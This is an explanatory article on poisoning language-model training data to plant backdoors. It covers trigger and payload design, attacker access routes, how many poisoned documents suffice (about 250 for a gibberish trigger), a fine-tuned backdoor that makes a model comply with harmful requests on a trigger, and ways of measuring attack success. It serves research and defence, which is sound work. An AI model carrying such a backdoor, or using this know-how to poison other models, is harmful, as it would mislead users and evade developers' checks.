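# How Easily Language Models Learn Simple Triggers and Multi-Step Behaviours from Poisoned or Fine-Tuning Data

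## Triggers, poisoned data and the kinds of behaviour compared

Data poisoning means placing chosen examples in a model's training data to change what the model learns. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn from text, so anyone who supplies part of that text has some influence over the result. An attacker can use that influence to plant a backdoor, which is a trained behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue. Researchers have planted very simple backdoors with a few hundred examples. Attempts to teach behaviours that take several steps of inference have had much less consistent results, partly because different experiments have used "complex" to mean different things.

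### The stages of training

A language model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a strength called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, explains that training adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. People don't write the resulting rules by hand and can't simply read them off the weights.

Pretraining is the longest stage. The model is trained on an enormous amount of text, most of it from the public web, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). It can then continue text fluently, but it does not reliably answer questions or refuse harmful ones. Post-training turns it into an assistant, or into an agent that can run commands and use other software. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model still learns to predict tokens, but from examples that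 pair a request with a good answer. They may then use preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and a scoring procedure rewards the good ones. "Fine-tuning" can also mean any further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, such as a company's own paperwork.

The training stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for a family of open models, with pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the smaller of the models that reason step by step, fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples and preference tuning about 200,000 pairs, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). If 250 of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, they would make up roughly one in nine thousand. The same 250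 would be a far smaller share of the pretraining data, and whatever the model learned from them there would still have to survive post-training.

### Where an attacker can reach the data

Public web text gives outsiders the most opportunity to poison training data. Developers scrape it from so many sources that they cannot inspect it all, and some datasets are only lists of web addresses, where someone else can later gain control of the content, as NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points out in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. An outsider doesn't need to own a page. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated comments on other people's websites and estimated that an attempt on a given page has about a 0.13 per cent chance of ending up in training data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*,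 Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) assume that the outsider can add documents to the pretraining text but knows nothing about the model, the clean data or the later training, because developers usually curate post-training data in private.

Even when fine-tuning and preference data are private, they often come from many human contributors, and an attacker might be among them. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, mention outside contractors as a possible route, but note that researchers have studied its feasibility less than that of web poisoning.

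Fine-tuning services put the attacker in a stronger position. Several companies let customers fine-tune a model on uploaded examples while the weights stay on the company's servers. The attacker can be the customer, who writes the entire dataset. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, counts such interfaces among the ways to undo a model's safety training. The datasets can be very small. In one fine-tuning attack that the survey evaluated, 20 of 440 examples carried the trigger. Attackers have the most control when they publish model weights. Many developers build on models that someone else trained and published, and the publisher could have added a backdoor during training.

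The number of examples a behaviour needs therefore matters more for attacks through web pages or contributed data, where it can determine whether the attack is feasible at all. Someone who controls the whole dataset can write as many examples as needed, and will care more about whether the model can learn the behaviour and whether anyone will notice. There have been few real cases so far. NIST considers poisoning difficult to carry out in practice, and the incidents it lists, including Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 and attempts to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, involved older systems that kept learning from what users sent them.

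### Trigger, payload and backdoor

Suppose a model answers English questions in English, but switches to German whenever the message contains a certain ordinary first name. The name is the trigger, the feature of the input that switches on the trained behaviour. The German answer is the payload, the output or action that the trigger produces. The backdoor is the whole arrangement, including the model's normal behaviour when the name is missing. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) uses this backdoor.

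A backdoored model behaves abnormally when the trigger is present and normally otherwise. The normal behaviour matters because a model that always answered in German, for example, would be useless to an attacker, since users would notice immediately. A backdoored model can pass ordinary tests if they do not include the trigger. To avoid detection, a precise backdoor should also ignore cues that only resemble the trigger, such as a similar name.

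Some real models have language-switching backdoors. The technical report *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of open French and English models. Their makers deliberately inserted 25,600 training documents in which a sequence of three Latin words precedes a switch from English to German, and another 25,600 for a switch to French. Each document appeared once in a training run of trillions of tokens. On 1,000 new web documents with the German trigger, the smallest model (1.5 billion weights) switched 89.6 per cent of the time and the largest (24 billion) 99.0 per cent.

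Switching to German is a practical choice of backdoor behaviour because a sudden change of language is abnormal at every stage of training. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests shows no effect in a freshly pretrained model, which has not yet learned to refuse anything. Souly and colleagues add that the language switch is easy to score objectively and that models don't score better on it merely because they are more capable. It is also harmless, which matters when researchers release the models.

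The model already knows German, however, which limits the usefulness of this behaviour as a yardstick. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) examined the Gaperon models' attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. They compared the ten heads most involved in responding to the trigger with the ten most involved in ordinary French or German. The overlap, measured as the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both groups, was between 0.18 and 0.43, where chance would give less than 0.01. The poisoned documents seem to have linked the trigger to components the model already used for that language. The evidence is stronger for German. Disabling the shared heads had little effect on the French output of the two larger models, perhaps because they had read so much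 French that they produced it by default. The number of examples in such an experiment therefore measures how much data is needed to link a trigger to an existing ability. A model would also have to learn any payload it could not already produce, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing components in the same way.

### Written and unwritten reasoning

Some tasks require intermediate results. For example, to name the language people speak in the city where a certain person lives, a model must first identify the city. It can write out such steps before its answer, which is called written reasoning or chain of thought. It can also carry them out inside the network and output only the answer, which is called unwritten or latent reasoning. In the Olmo 3 family, the "Think" models write a long trace before answering, while the "Instruct" models reply directly.

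Writing down an intermediate result changes how the model can use it. To produce each token, the model passes information once through a fixed stack of layers (32 in the Gaperon model with 8 billion weights). Once the model writes down an intermediate result, it becomes part of the input, and every later token can build on it. Otherwise, the result has to form in the earlier layers and still be usable in the later ones in the same pass.

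Some processing inside the network is not a step of inference, however. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traced the French trigger through that same model. Early layers combine the pieces of the trigger, middle layers carry the signal in a form that detectors trained to recognise French mostly miss, and the last layer turns it into French words. Despite all this hidden processing, the rule is still "this cue, that language", whereas a multi-step behaviour requires the model to work out an intermediate result, like the city in the example.

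Length is also a poor guide to how complex a behaviour is. A model might output a memorised German paragraph of 300 words whenever the trigger appears, and each word would follow from the trigger and the words before it without any inference. The gibberish in the poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues ran to between 400 and 900 tokens, and it is about the simplest payload there is. A one-word answer, however, can depend on three facts. A payload can also be serious without being complex. The terminal command in the agent experiments of Hu and colleagues could give an attacker control of a user's machine, but it is a fixed string.

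*Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on reasoning models, distinguishes two kinds of backdoor. In the first, the trigger leads directly to the output, bypassing the model's written reasoning. In the second, the backdoor corrupts the intermediate steps so that a plausible-looking argument leads to the attacker's conclusion.

### Four kinds of complexity

If the trigger is a first name, the model only has to notice a word, but if it is a condition, the model has to work out whether the condition is met. For example, it might have to answer in German if the date in the message falls on a weekend, if the question is about gardening, or only if the name appears and the question is about gardening. The date requires a calculation, and the double condition requires the model to hold back when only one half is true. Souly and colleagues list earlier experiments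 with triggers other than fixed strings, including a sentence structure, a writing style and the discussion of events after the model's release. Even with a fixed string, a model can learn a looser trigger than its designers intended. The model tested by Kulumba and colleagues learned the three words of the French trigger more as a set than as a sequence. When they rearranged the words, it still switched at least 96 per cent of the time in four of the five new orders, and about 70 per cent of the time when the words were fully reversed.

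The payload can also be complex. If the model gave the same German sentence in reply to every question, it would not have to compose anything. Answering each question in German requires a different response each time, but it draws on two things the model already does, answering questions and writing German. A more demanding payload would be a German answer suited to the user's own command of the language, which the model would have to judge from a few clumsy German phrases in the message. The model would have to compose that answer for the situation, because no training example could supply the wording in advance.

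Behaviours also differ in the steps between trigger and payload. For example, the rule might be that the model answers in the language of the city where a named person lives, and one training document might mention that she lives in Vienna. A model that writes out its reasoning can write "Vienna", then "German", before it answers. A model that has to answer immediately must get from the name to the city and from the city to the language before its first word. The trigger is still a plain name and the payload is still plain German, so all the added difficulty comes from the unwritten steps between them.

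A behaviour may also have to extend to situations that the training examples never showed. If every example has the name in a short factual question, the model might or might not switch to German halfway through a long conversation about a spreadsheet, or in the notes it writes while operating a computer. Any sound test uses new inputs, but these can differ from the training data slightly or greatly. The Gaperon test documents were new web pages much like the training pages. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, the behaviour had to carry over from pretraining documents to a working agent, in a conversation format that none of the poisoned documents used. That backdoor has a simple payload but must generalise far, so it has no obvious place on a single scale from simple to complex.

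### The question left open

Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to make models of several sizes produce gibberish in response to a trigger. They tested a narrow set of backdoors and left to later work whether more complex behaviours, such as harmful actions by agents, need more data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise says that their result makes poisoning of the data supply more plausible, but does not show that 250 documents could teach a leading model an elaborate scheme for stealing data.

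A rule with several conditions may take more poisoned examples to teach, because many simpler rules fit the same few cases. On the other hand, a capable model already has most of the parts, such as the ability to write German, and if the poisoned data only has to connect them, the number of examples needed might stay small however complex the behaviour is. To find out, an experimenter would have to change one kind of complexity at a time and keep the model, the training stage and the style of the examples the same. Published results seldom allow that comparison. The Gaperon team used about a hundred times as many documents for its German trigger as Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish, but it did not look for the smallest number that would work, so the difference doesn't show whether German is harder to teach.

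## How learning difficulty is measured

To find the smallest number of poisoned examples needed to teach a model a behaviour, the experimenter trains copies of the same model with the same clean data and settings, changing only the number of poisoned examples, for instance 10, 20, 40 and 80. The experimenter then tests each copy on a few hundred new inputs that contain the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of these inputs on which the payload appears. As the number of poisoned examples increases, this rate typically stays near zero, then climbs and levels off. The learning difficulty of the behaviour is the number of poisoned examples at which the rate reaches a stated level, such as 80 per cent.

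The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the whole setup. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, the number needed for 80 per cent success rose from 20 to 90 as they lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, while keeping the trigger and payload the same. The choice of model can matter even more. In *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss* (2024), Yang, Zhou and colleagues put the same trigger into 1 per cent of the training examples for several models that write program code. A model with 125 million weights produced the malicious code on 1.2 per cent of triggered inputs, compared with 58 per cent for a model with 220 million.

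### Checks on the success rate

Attack success rate alone doesn't show that a model has learned a trigger, because a model that answered everything in German would score 100 per cent. Clean accuracy, the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves normally, would reveal the problem because it would be zero. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share for inputs with a similar but wrong cue, and it shows whether the model responds to a much looser trigger than the intended one. Suppose an experimenter tries 200 inputs of each kind and gets German answers to 190 with the right name, 2 with no name and 60 with a similar name. The attack success rate is 95 per cent and clean accuracy is 99 per cent, but near-trigger accuracy is only 70 per cent. Ordinary users would rarely notice this backdoor, but the model has not learned to respond only to the exact name.

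Near-trigger accuracy depends on which wrong cues the experimenter tries. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) describes some tests that use only part of a trigger phrase and others that use a synonym. A model could pass one of these tests and fail the other.

It also helps to test the triggered inputs on a model trained without poison. If that model produces the payload too, the inputs themselves are prompting it. Hu and colleagues ran this control for their terminal command, and the clean models never produced the command. Experimenters usually check general ability as well, since poison might make a model worse at everything. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) fitted a power law to the decline in general quality as the poison rate rises, which is a different quantity from attack success.

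Some payloads, such as gibberish, have no clear yes-or-no test. Souly and colleagues scored gibberish by its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 means that, on average, the next token is as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. They compared the model's output with and without the trigger and treated a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text had visibly broken down by then. This threshold applies to an average over many outputs, so it isn't equivalent to 80 per cent of answers switching to German, and counts for the two payloads are only roughly comparable.

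### Poison count, poison rate and training steps

A poison rate can make an attack look smaller than it is. In the main experiments of Hu and colleagues, poison made up 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text, or about 500,000 documents. The document count gives a better idea of the work involved, since the attacker has to write and place each document. Documents vary in length, though. At their lowest rate, Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents, ten times as many as the 250 gibberish documents of Souly and colleagues, but the total amount of text was only slightly larger, at about 500,000 tokens compared with about 420,000.

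The clean data can also change the result. *Homeopathic Learning* reports that poisoned examples failed to produce a backdoor on their own but produced a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task (explained in the section on how models learn the trigger). A poison count therefore means little without a description of the clean data used with it.

Researchers can also count gradient steps, the individual updates to a model's weights. Developers feed in training data in batches and update the weights once per batch, so ten poisoned examples influence ten updates if they are spread across ten batches, but only one if they share a batch. Souly and colleagues found that models needed more poisoned examples when each batch contained many of them, and suggested that learning a backdoor takes a certain number of successive updates. In one experiment, a model learned the German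 switch in about four updates, but each batch held 1,024 poisoned texts, or roughly 4,100 in all. GPT-3.5 Turbo, updated after every example, needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples. The models and learning rates also differed, so batching explains only part of the gap.

### Loss compared with chance

Success rates can miss partial learning. Suppose the correct answer is always one of 20 cities, and a model has learned to rule out ten wrong ones. It will still be right only one time in ten, which a small test can't easily distinguish from the one in 20 expected by chance. The loss shows the progress more clearly. It is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, so it falls from 4.3 bits when all 20 cities are equally likely to 3.3 bits when ten equally likely cities remain.

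A falling loss can also have a trivial cause, such as the model learning that the answer is always a city. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) controlled for this by shuffling the correct answers among the test questions and recalculating the loss. If the loss is the same before and after shuffling, the model has learned what answers look like but not which answer belongs to which question. They used questions that require two facts (see the section on combining learned facts), but the same comparison would work for any payload that depends on the input.

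### How early a model fits the poison

Experimenters can also measure difficulty within a single training run by comparing how quickly the loss falls on poisoned and clean examples. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, did this with image classifiers. They poisoned 10 per cent of a set of small photographs and tried nine kinds of attack. The loss fell much faster on the poisoned pictures in every case, and it fell fastest for the most successful attacks. Li and colleagues argue that this is a built-in weakness of backdoors, because a trigger that was hard to learn would need many more poisoned examples.

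Defenders cannot easily filter the data by loss. Some poisoned pictures kept a high loss, and certain attacks worked with only 50 or 100 poisoned examples, so missing a few could be enough for an attack to succeed. Later in training, many clean pictures also had a low loss.

Studies of language models have given conflicting results. In *Setting the Trap*, Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) kept the weights of a pretrained language model fixed and trained a small classifier on the output of its lower layers to judge whether sentences were favourable. They poisoned 5 per cent of the sentences. Within 300 steps the classifier had fitted the poisoned sentences, but its loss on the clean ones was still much higher. The lower layers mainly encode words and phrases, which is enough to recognise a trigger but not to understand a whole sentence.

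When the whole of a pretrained model is fine-tuned, it can learn its intended task before the backdoor, the reverse of the order in the image classifiers. *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) describes an early stage of training in which the model learns only the intended task, and Yang and colleagues found the same order in their code models. This is probably because a pretrained model already knows most of what the task requires but has to learn the link between trigger and payload, whereas the image classifiers had to learn both from scratch. How early a model learns a backdoor therefore shows only how hard the backdoor is relative to the clean task learned with it, and can't be used to rank backdoors learned alongside different tasks.

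### Code length

A model can reach 80 per cent success on two behaviours after the same number of training examples, even if it learned one steadily and the other in a late jump. Prequential code length captures this difference by summing the loss over the whole course of learning.

The name comes from a thought experiment about sending messages. Two people have identical copies of a model and the same list of inputs, but only one has the correct outputs. The sender transmits the outputs one at a time, using a code that gives short messages to whatever the model considers likely. After each output, both people train their copies on it. The better the model predicts, the shorter the next message. For n examples, the total length in bits is

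L = −log₂ p₀(y₁ | x₁) − log₂ p₁(y₂ | x₂) − … − log₂ pₙ₋₁(yₙ | xₙ)

where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its correct output, and pᵢ₋₁ is the probability given by the model after training on the first i − 1 examples. Each example thus counts before the model has learned from it.

Suppose a payload is one of 16 words, all equally likely at first. The table shows a model learning a rule with a fixed cue and, in a separate run, a rule with two conditions. The numbers are invented.

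| Poisoned example | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cue: probability of the correct word | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Loss in bits | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Two conditions: probability of the correct word | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | |
| Loss in bits | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 14 |

By the sixth example the model predicts the word perfectly in both runs, but the rule with two conditions has taken twice as many bits. As a real example, *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) reports that a network learning to read handwritten digits could encode all the training labels in 4,100 bits, about 2 per cent of their uncompressed length.

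The total needs a correction when part of the output is unpredictable. If a payload consists of tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 200,000, each token costs about 17.6 bits even for a model that has learned the backdoor perfectly. By raw code length, gibberish would look like one of the hardest payloads to learn. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the cost that remains at the end:

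excess description length = L − n × (average loss of the final model on new examples)

On a graph of loss during training, the excess is the area between the curve and its final level, as *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) points out. If the labels are pure noise, the excess is zero on average, because nothing the model learns from them helps with new examples. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that a closely related quantity is an upper limit on the information that training has stored in the weights.

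Donoway and colleagues want to distinguish teaching a model something new from drawing out an ability it already has. One example can draw out an ability if it shows the model which of a few known rules applies. A new ability may have several parts, and the model may not generalise until it has seen them all. If each example shows one of ten equally likely parts at random, it takes about 29 examples on average to see every part. A complex backdoor could therefore need more poisoned examples even if no single part was hard to learn.

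For backdoors, the average loss should cover only triggered examples, because a rule that affects one input in a thousand barely changes the average over all inputs. It should also cover only the part of the output that contains the payload, since otherwise the measure includes the difficulty of learning a layout or a standard opening phrase. Code length, like the poison count, also depends on the learning rate and the order of the examples. It measures how well a model predicts a payload someone else has written, so experimenters still have to check whether the model produces the payload on its own.

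### One attempt or many

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same input can produce the payload on one attempt and a normal answer on the next. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt produces it. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. If every attempt on a prompt succeeds independently with probability p, then

Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 8 per cent, all 32 attempts fail with probability 0.92³², or about 7 per cent, so pass@32 is about 93 per cent. Measuring pass@32 can therefore make a backdoor that fails on most individual attempts look almost certain to work.

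Converting an average Pass@32 into an average Pass@1 also requires knowing how the successes are spread over the prompts. If every prompt yields the payload 8 per cent of the time, the average Pass@32 is 93 per cent. It is also 93 per cent if 93 per cent of prompts always yield the payload and the rest never do, but Pass@1 is then 93 per cent instead of 8 per cent. Hu and colleagues report both measures. The table compares their results, averaged over three training runs, with the Pass@32 that the formula would give if every prompt and run had the same success rate.

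| Model and trigger | Pass@1 | Pass@32 from the formula | Pass@32 measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights, ordinary text | 50.9% | over 99.9% | 92.7% |
| 1.7 billion weights, ordinary text | 10.9% | 97.5% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion weights, rare string | 1.8% | 44% | 10.5% |

The measured values are lower because some prompts and some training runs produced the payload far more readily than others. Hu and colleagues prefer Pass@32 because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for estimating danger, but Souly and colleagues measured German-switching over single outputs, so their rates should be compared with the single-output rate of 50.9 per cent rather than the Pass@32 of 92.7 per cent. Accidental activations also add up over repeated attempts. Hu and colleagues saw the payload in at most 0.06 per cent of outputs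 on prompts without the trigger, which could mean that up to 2 per cent of such prompts produce it at least once in 32 attempts.

### Other reasons for different results

A study can measure success by what a model writes or by what it does. Hu and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the output contained the command, but they did not run the command. They asked another language model to judge samples of the outputs, and it rated 98.5 per cent of the commands as working for one trigger and 93.7 per cent for the other. The gap between writing a plan and carrying it out could be much larger for a longer task.

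New test inputs can still be close to the training examples. Hu and colleagues used a kind of file path as their ordinary-text trigger. Their models responded almost equally often to new paths and to paths from the poisoned examples, but the new paths followed the same pattern. A behaviour tested on such close variants will look easier to learn than one tested in unfamiliar situations.

Results can vary widely by chance between training runs. Experimenters repeat a run with different random seeds, which change details such as the starting weights or the order of the data. Three runs of the 1.7-billion-weight model gave Pass@32 values from 24 to 84 per cent after the full training process. When Hu and colleagues later tried lower poison rates, they could do only one run at each. The agent produced the payload on 0.8 per cent of prompts at one rate and on 1.4 per cent at a rate 20 times lower,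 a difference they attributed to noise. With only one run at each count, experimenters can easily misjudge the threshold.

Which of two behaviours looks harder to learn can depend on the success threshold. Suppose one behaviour reaches 50 per cent success after 40 examples and 90 per cent after 400, while another reaches 50 per cent after 100 and 90 per cent after 150. The first is easier to learn if the threshold is 50 per cent, but harder if it is 90 per cent. Experimenters could get either result by choosing the threshold after seeing the learning curves, so they should choose it beforehand and publish the full curves.

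The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on how they are labelled. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* found that wrongly labelled examples achieved similar or better success with at least 25 times fewer examples than correctly labelled ones, which are harder to spot. If one study uses wrong labels for a simple behaviour and another uses correct labels for a complex one, the labels alone could account for a large difference in the counts. The counts could also differ greatly if one model could already produce the payload and the other had to learn it.

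### Varying only the inference steps

A fairer test would keep the output the same and change only the number of steps needed to reach it. An experimenter could teach a model facts about 200 invented people living in 40 invented towns, with two towns for each of 20 real languages. Facts about the people and the towns would be in separate documents. The experimenter would then make three poisoned datasets with the same trigger word and always use the name of a language as the payload.

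In the "repeat" dataset, the input mentions the language and the model only has to copy it. In the "town" dataset, the input mentions a town and the model has to recall which language people speak there. In the "person" dataset, the input mentions a person, so the model has to work out the town first. The payload is one word in all three, and a guess is right one time in 20. The model, clean data, wording, learning rate and trigger frequency would also be the same. The experimenter would save one of the two towns for each language, along with its residents, for the tests, so that the model could not simply remember the answers from the poisoned data.

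Before adding any poison, the experimenter should check that the model can recall each fact separately. Otherwise, a failure on the "person" inputs might only show that the model never learned where someone lives. It would also be useful to ask the model, without a trigger, which language is spoken in a person's town. If the model can't answer immediately, the poison has to teach it to combine the facts as well as to respond to the trigger.

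The experimenter would then train on each dataset with a range of poison counts and several seeds. If the "person" curve had the same shape as the others but required four times as many examples, that factor of four would measure the difficulty added by the extra steps. If the curve stayed at one in 20 at every count, adding more poison would not help, and the difficulty could not be expressed as a number of examples.

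Even a flat curve might reflect the use of invented facts more than the difficulty of inference. Balesni and colleagues found that models could not combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with one from pretraining. The experiment should therefore include a version with real towns. It could also let the model write out its reasoning, but the "person" outputs would then be longer, so the experimenter would have to add irrelevant sentences to the "repeat" and "town" outputs to keep the lengths equal.

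## Gibberish on a trigger, learned from 250 documents

Before 2025, experiments on poisoned pretraining data usually measured the poison as a share of the whole dataset. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, and assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1 per cent of them, or 100 million tokens. If attackers always needed the same share, they would have to write more poison for larger datasets, and the largest models would be the hardest to attack. Souly and colleagues, including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, tested this assumption by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean data.

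### Four goals at one poison rate

Zhang and colleagues poisoned separate models for four goals. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning to see which effects remained in the finished chatbots.

| Goal | Trigger | What the model has to produce | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Yes | Random characters | Gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
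| Leaking the prompt | Yes | A copy of text already in the input | Above 1 billion weights, more text leaked than with a hand-written extraction request |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | A coherent harmful answer | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Favouring a product or a false claim | No | The chosen side of a comparison | A consistent shift towards the chosen side |

The poison for harmful requests did change the models, but their triggered answers were often incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models, trained on only about 5 per cent as much text as the originals they replicated, were too weak to learn the behaviour. The last goal has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor. Its test was also easier to pass, because the model only had to give the favoured answer a higher probability than the alternative, not write it.

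Zhang and colleagues tested lower poison rates only for gibberish, their strongest attack. It still worked at 0.001 per cent, or about a million tokens. But every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, so the rate and the number of poisoned tokens always changed together, and these runs can't show which one matters.

### Fixed counts and growing datasets

Souly and colleagues separated the two. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, a common ratio for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing. The smallest model was trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of data, for a total of eight combinations of model and dataset. In each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data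 at random and repeated the training with three random seeds, giving 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 models.

In the poisoned documents, random tokens followed the trigger. Souly and colleagues tested each model on 300 ordinary passages and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the average perplexity of the output by more than 50.

With 100 poisoned documents, no model learned the backdoor. With 250, models of every size did, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The poisoned documents had an average length of 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained

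250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens.

For the largest model, this was 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the data. For the smallest, the share was more than 20 times as high, at 0.0035 per cent, yet that model learned the backdoor no better. At the 0.1 per cent that Zhang and colleagues assumed, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 155,000 documents of this length.

Anthropic's published curves show when each model learned the backdoor. With 500 poisoned documents, all four sizes began to produce gibberish about a quarter of the way through training, after seeing about 125 of them. With 250 documents, the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models started a little over halfway through, after about 140 to 150. This would explain why 100 documents failed, since the other runs needed slightly more than that before the gibberish began.

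Souly and colleagues call the number of poisoned documents required "near-constant", but they measured it fairly coarsely. A model that needed 110 documents and one that needed 240 would both have failed at 100 and succeeded at 250. The 250-document curves do show a gap of this kind. The 2-billion-parameter model started to show the effect after about 110 poisoned documents and the 600-million-parameter model after about 190. The smaller model's perplexity also finished only about 240 higher, compared with 400 to 500 for the others. With 500 documents the gap disappeared.

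The extra runs with half and twice the data varied the amount of clean data fourfold without changing the model, and the backdoor still appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents. This makes it unlikely that the constant count comes from two effects cancelling out, with more clean data weakening the backdoor and larger models learning it from fewer examples.

### Why clean data dilutes the poison so little

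Clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they don't teach the model to do anything else when it appears. This is probably the main reason that adding more of them has so little effect. Halder and colleagues related the poison rate to a model's general writing quality, which is different because poisoned and clean text influence the same predictions.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, worked out a possible mechanism in a much simpler system, a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. The attacker takes a share π of the points in one class, shifts them by a distance α (the strength of the trigger) and gives them the label of the other class. If the neuron can only use fixed features of the points, the attack's success depends on πα². If it can also learn a new feature, that feature comes to line up with the trigger, and success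 depends on πα⁴. The strength needed for a given success rate is then

fixed features: α ∝ π^(−1/2)

learned features: α ∝ π^(−1/4)

When the poison rate falls by a factor of 100, the trigger has to become ten times stronger with fixed features but only about three times stronger with learned ones. Seddik and Seddik also trained neural networks on small images and found that networks that learned features could be poisoned with weaker triggers at every poison rate they tried. Their theory helps explain why dilution has only a weak effect, but it doesn't predict a constant number of poisoned documents, because the trigger still has to get stronger as the rate falls. It is also unclear what trigger strength would mean for a fixed phrase in text.

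### How densely the poison is packed

Training models from scratch is expensive, so Souly and colleagues ran more detailed tests on Pythia 6.9B, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. They resumed training from the halfway point and taught the model to switch from English to German on seeing a trigger. Across runs, the trigger appeared in 10, 25 or 50 per cent of the texts in each poisoned batch, and poisoned batches came at every step, every second step or every fifth. Spacing the poisoned batches further apart made almost no difference to the number of poisoned texts needed. With the same learning rate, checkpoints from a quarter of the way through training, halfway and almost the end also learned the switch after about the same number of poisoned batches.

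Putting more poisoned texts in each batch raised the total number needed, as Souly and colleagues' hypothesis about successive updates would predict. With 1,024 texts in a batch, 2,048 poisoned texts influence about 20 updates if they make up 10 per cent of each batch, but only 4 if they make up half. Texts in one batch all act on the same weights and push them in much the same direction, so many are redundant, whereas texts in later batches act on weights that earlier ones have already changed.

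Souly and colleagues did not test this hypothesis directly. The hypothesis makes little difference to attacks through web pages, since 250 documents scattered over Pythia's 143,000 batches would nearly all land in different ones. Fine-tuning uses far fewer batches, so having several poisoned examples in the same batch could matter more there. *Homeopathic Learning* reports fine-tuning experiments in which the minimum number of poisoned examples needed appeared to depend on the batch size.

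### Fine-tuning with a few dozen examples

For fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues chose a more dangerous payload. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. For each poisoned example they included one refusal of a harmful request without the trigger, and the rest of the data was harmless. The number of poisoned examples again largely determined success, even as the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. One model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96 per cent of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all of those that did not. Its near-trigger accuracy was 93 per cent.

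GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more examples to learn the same behaviour. Souly and colleagues could not tell why, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service. When they taught it to switch to German, it needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for 80 per cent success, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They fitted a formula to these results:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^b)

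where n is the total number of examples and b is the number of poisoned ones. Without poison, the exponent is 1 and the rate is close to zero. Each poisoned example shrinks the exponent by a tenth, which brings the rate closer to 1. Solving for b shows how little the size of the dataset matters. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 per cent success by only about 17 per cent. (The rounded figure of 0.9 is too imprecise to predict b itself, but it cancels out of this comparison.) Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would behave similarly over the range they studied, so this one is not a safe guide to much larger datasets.

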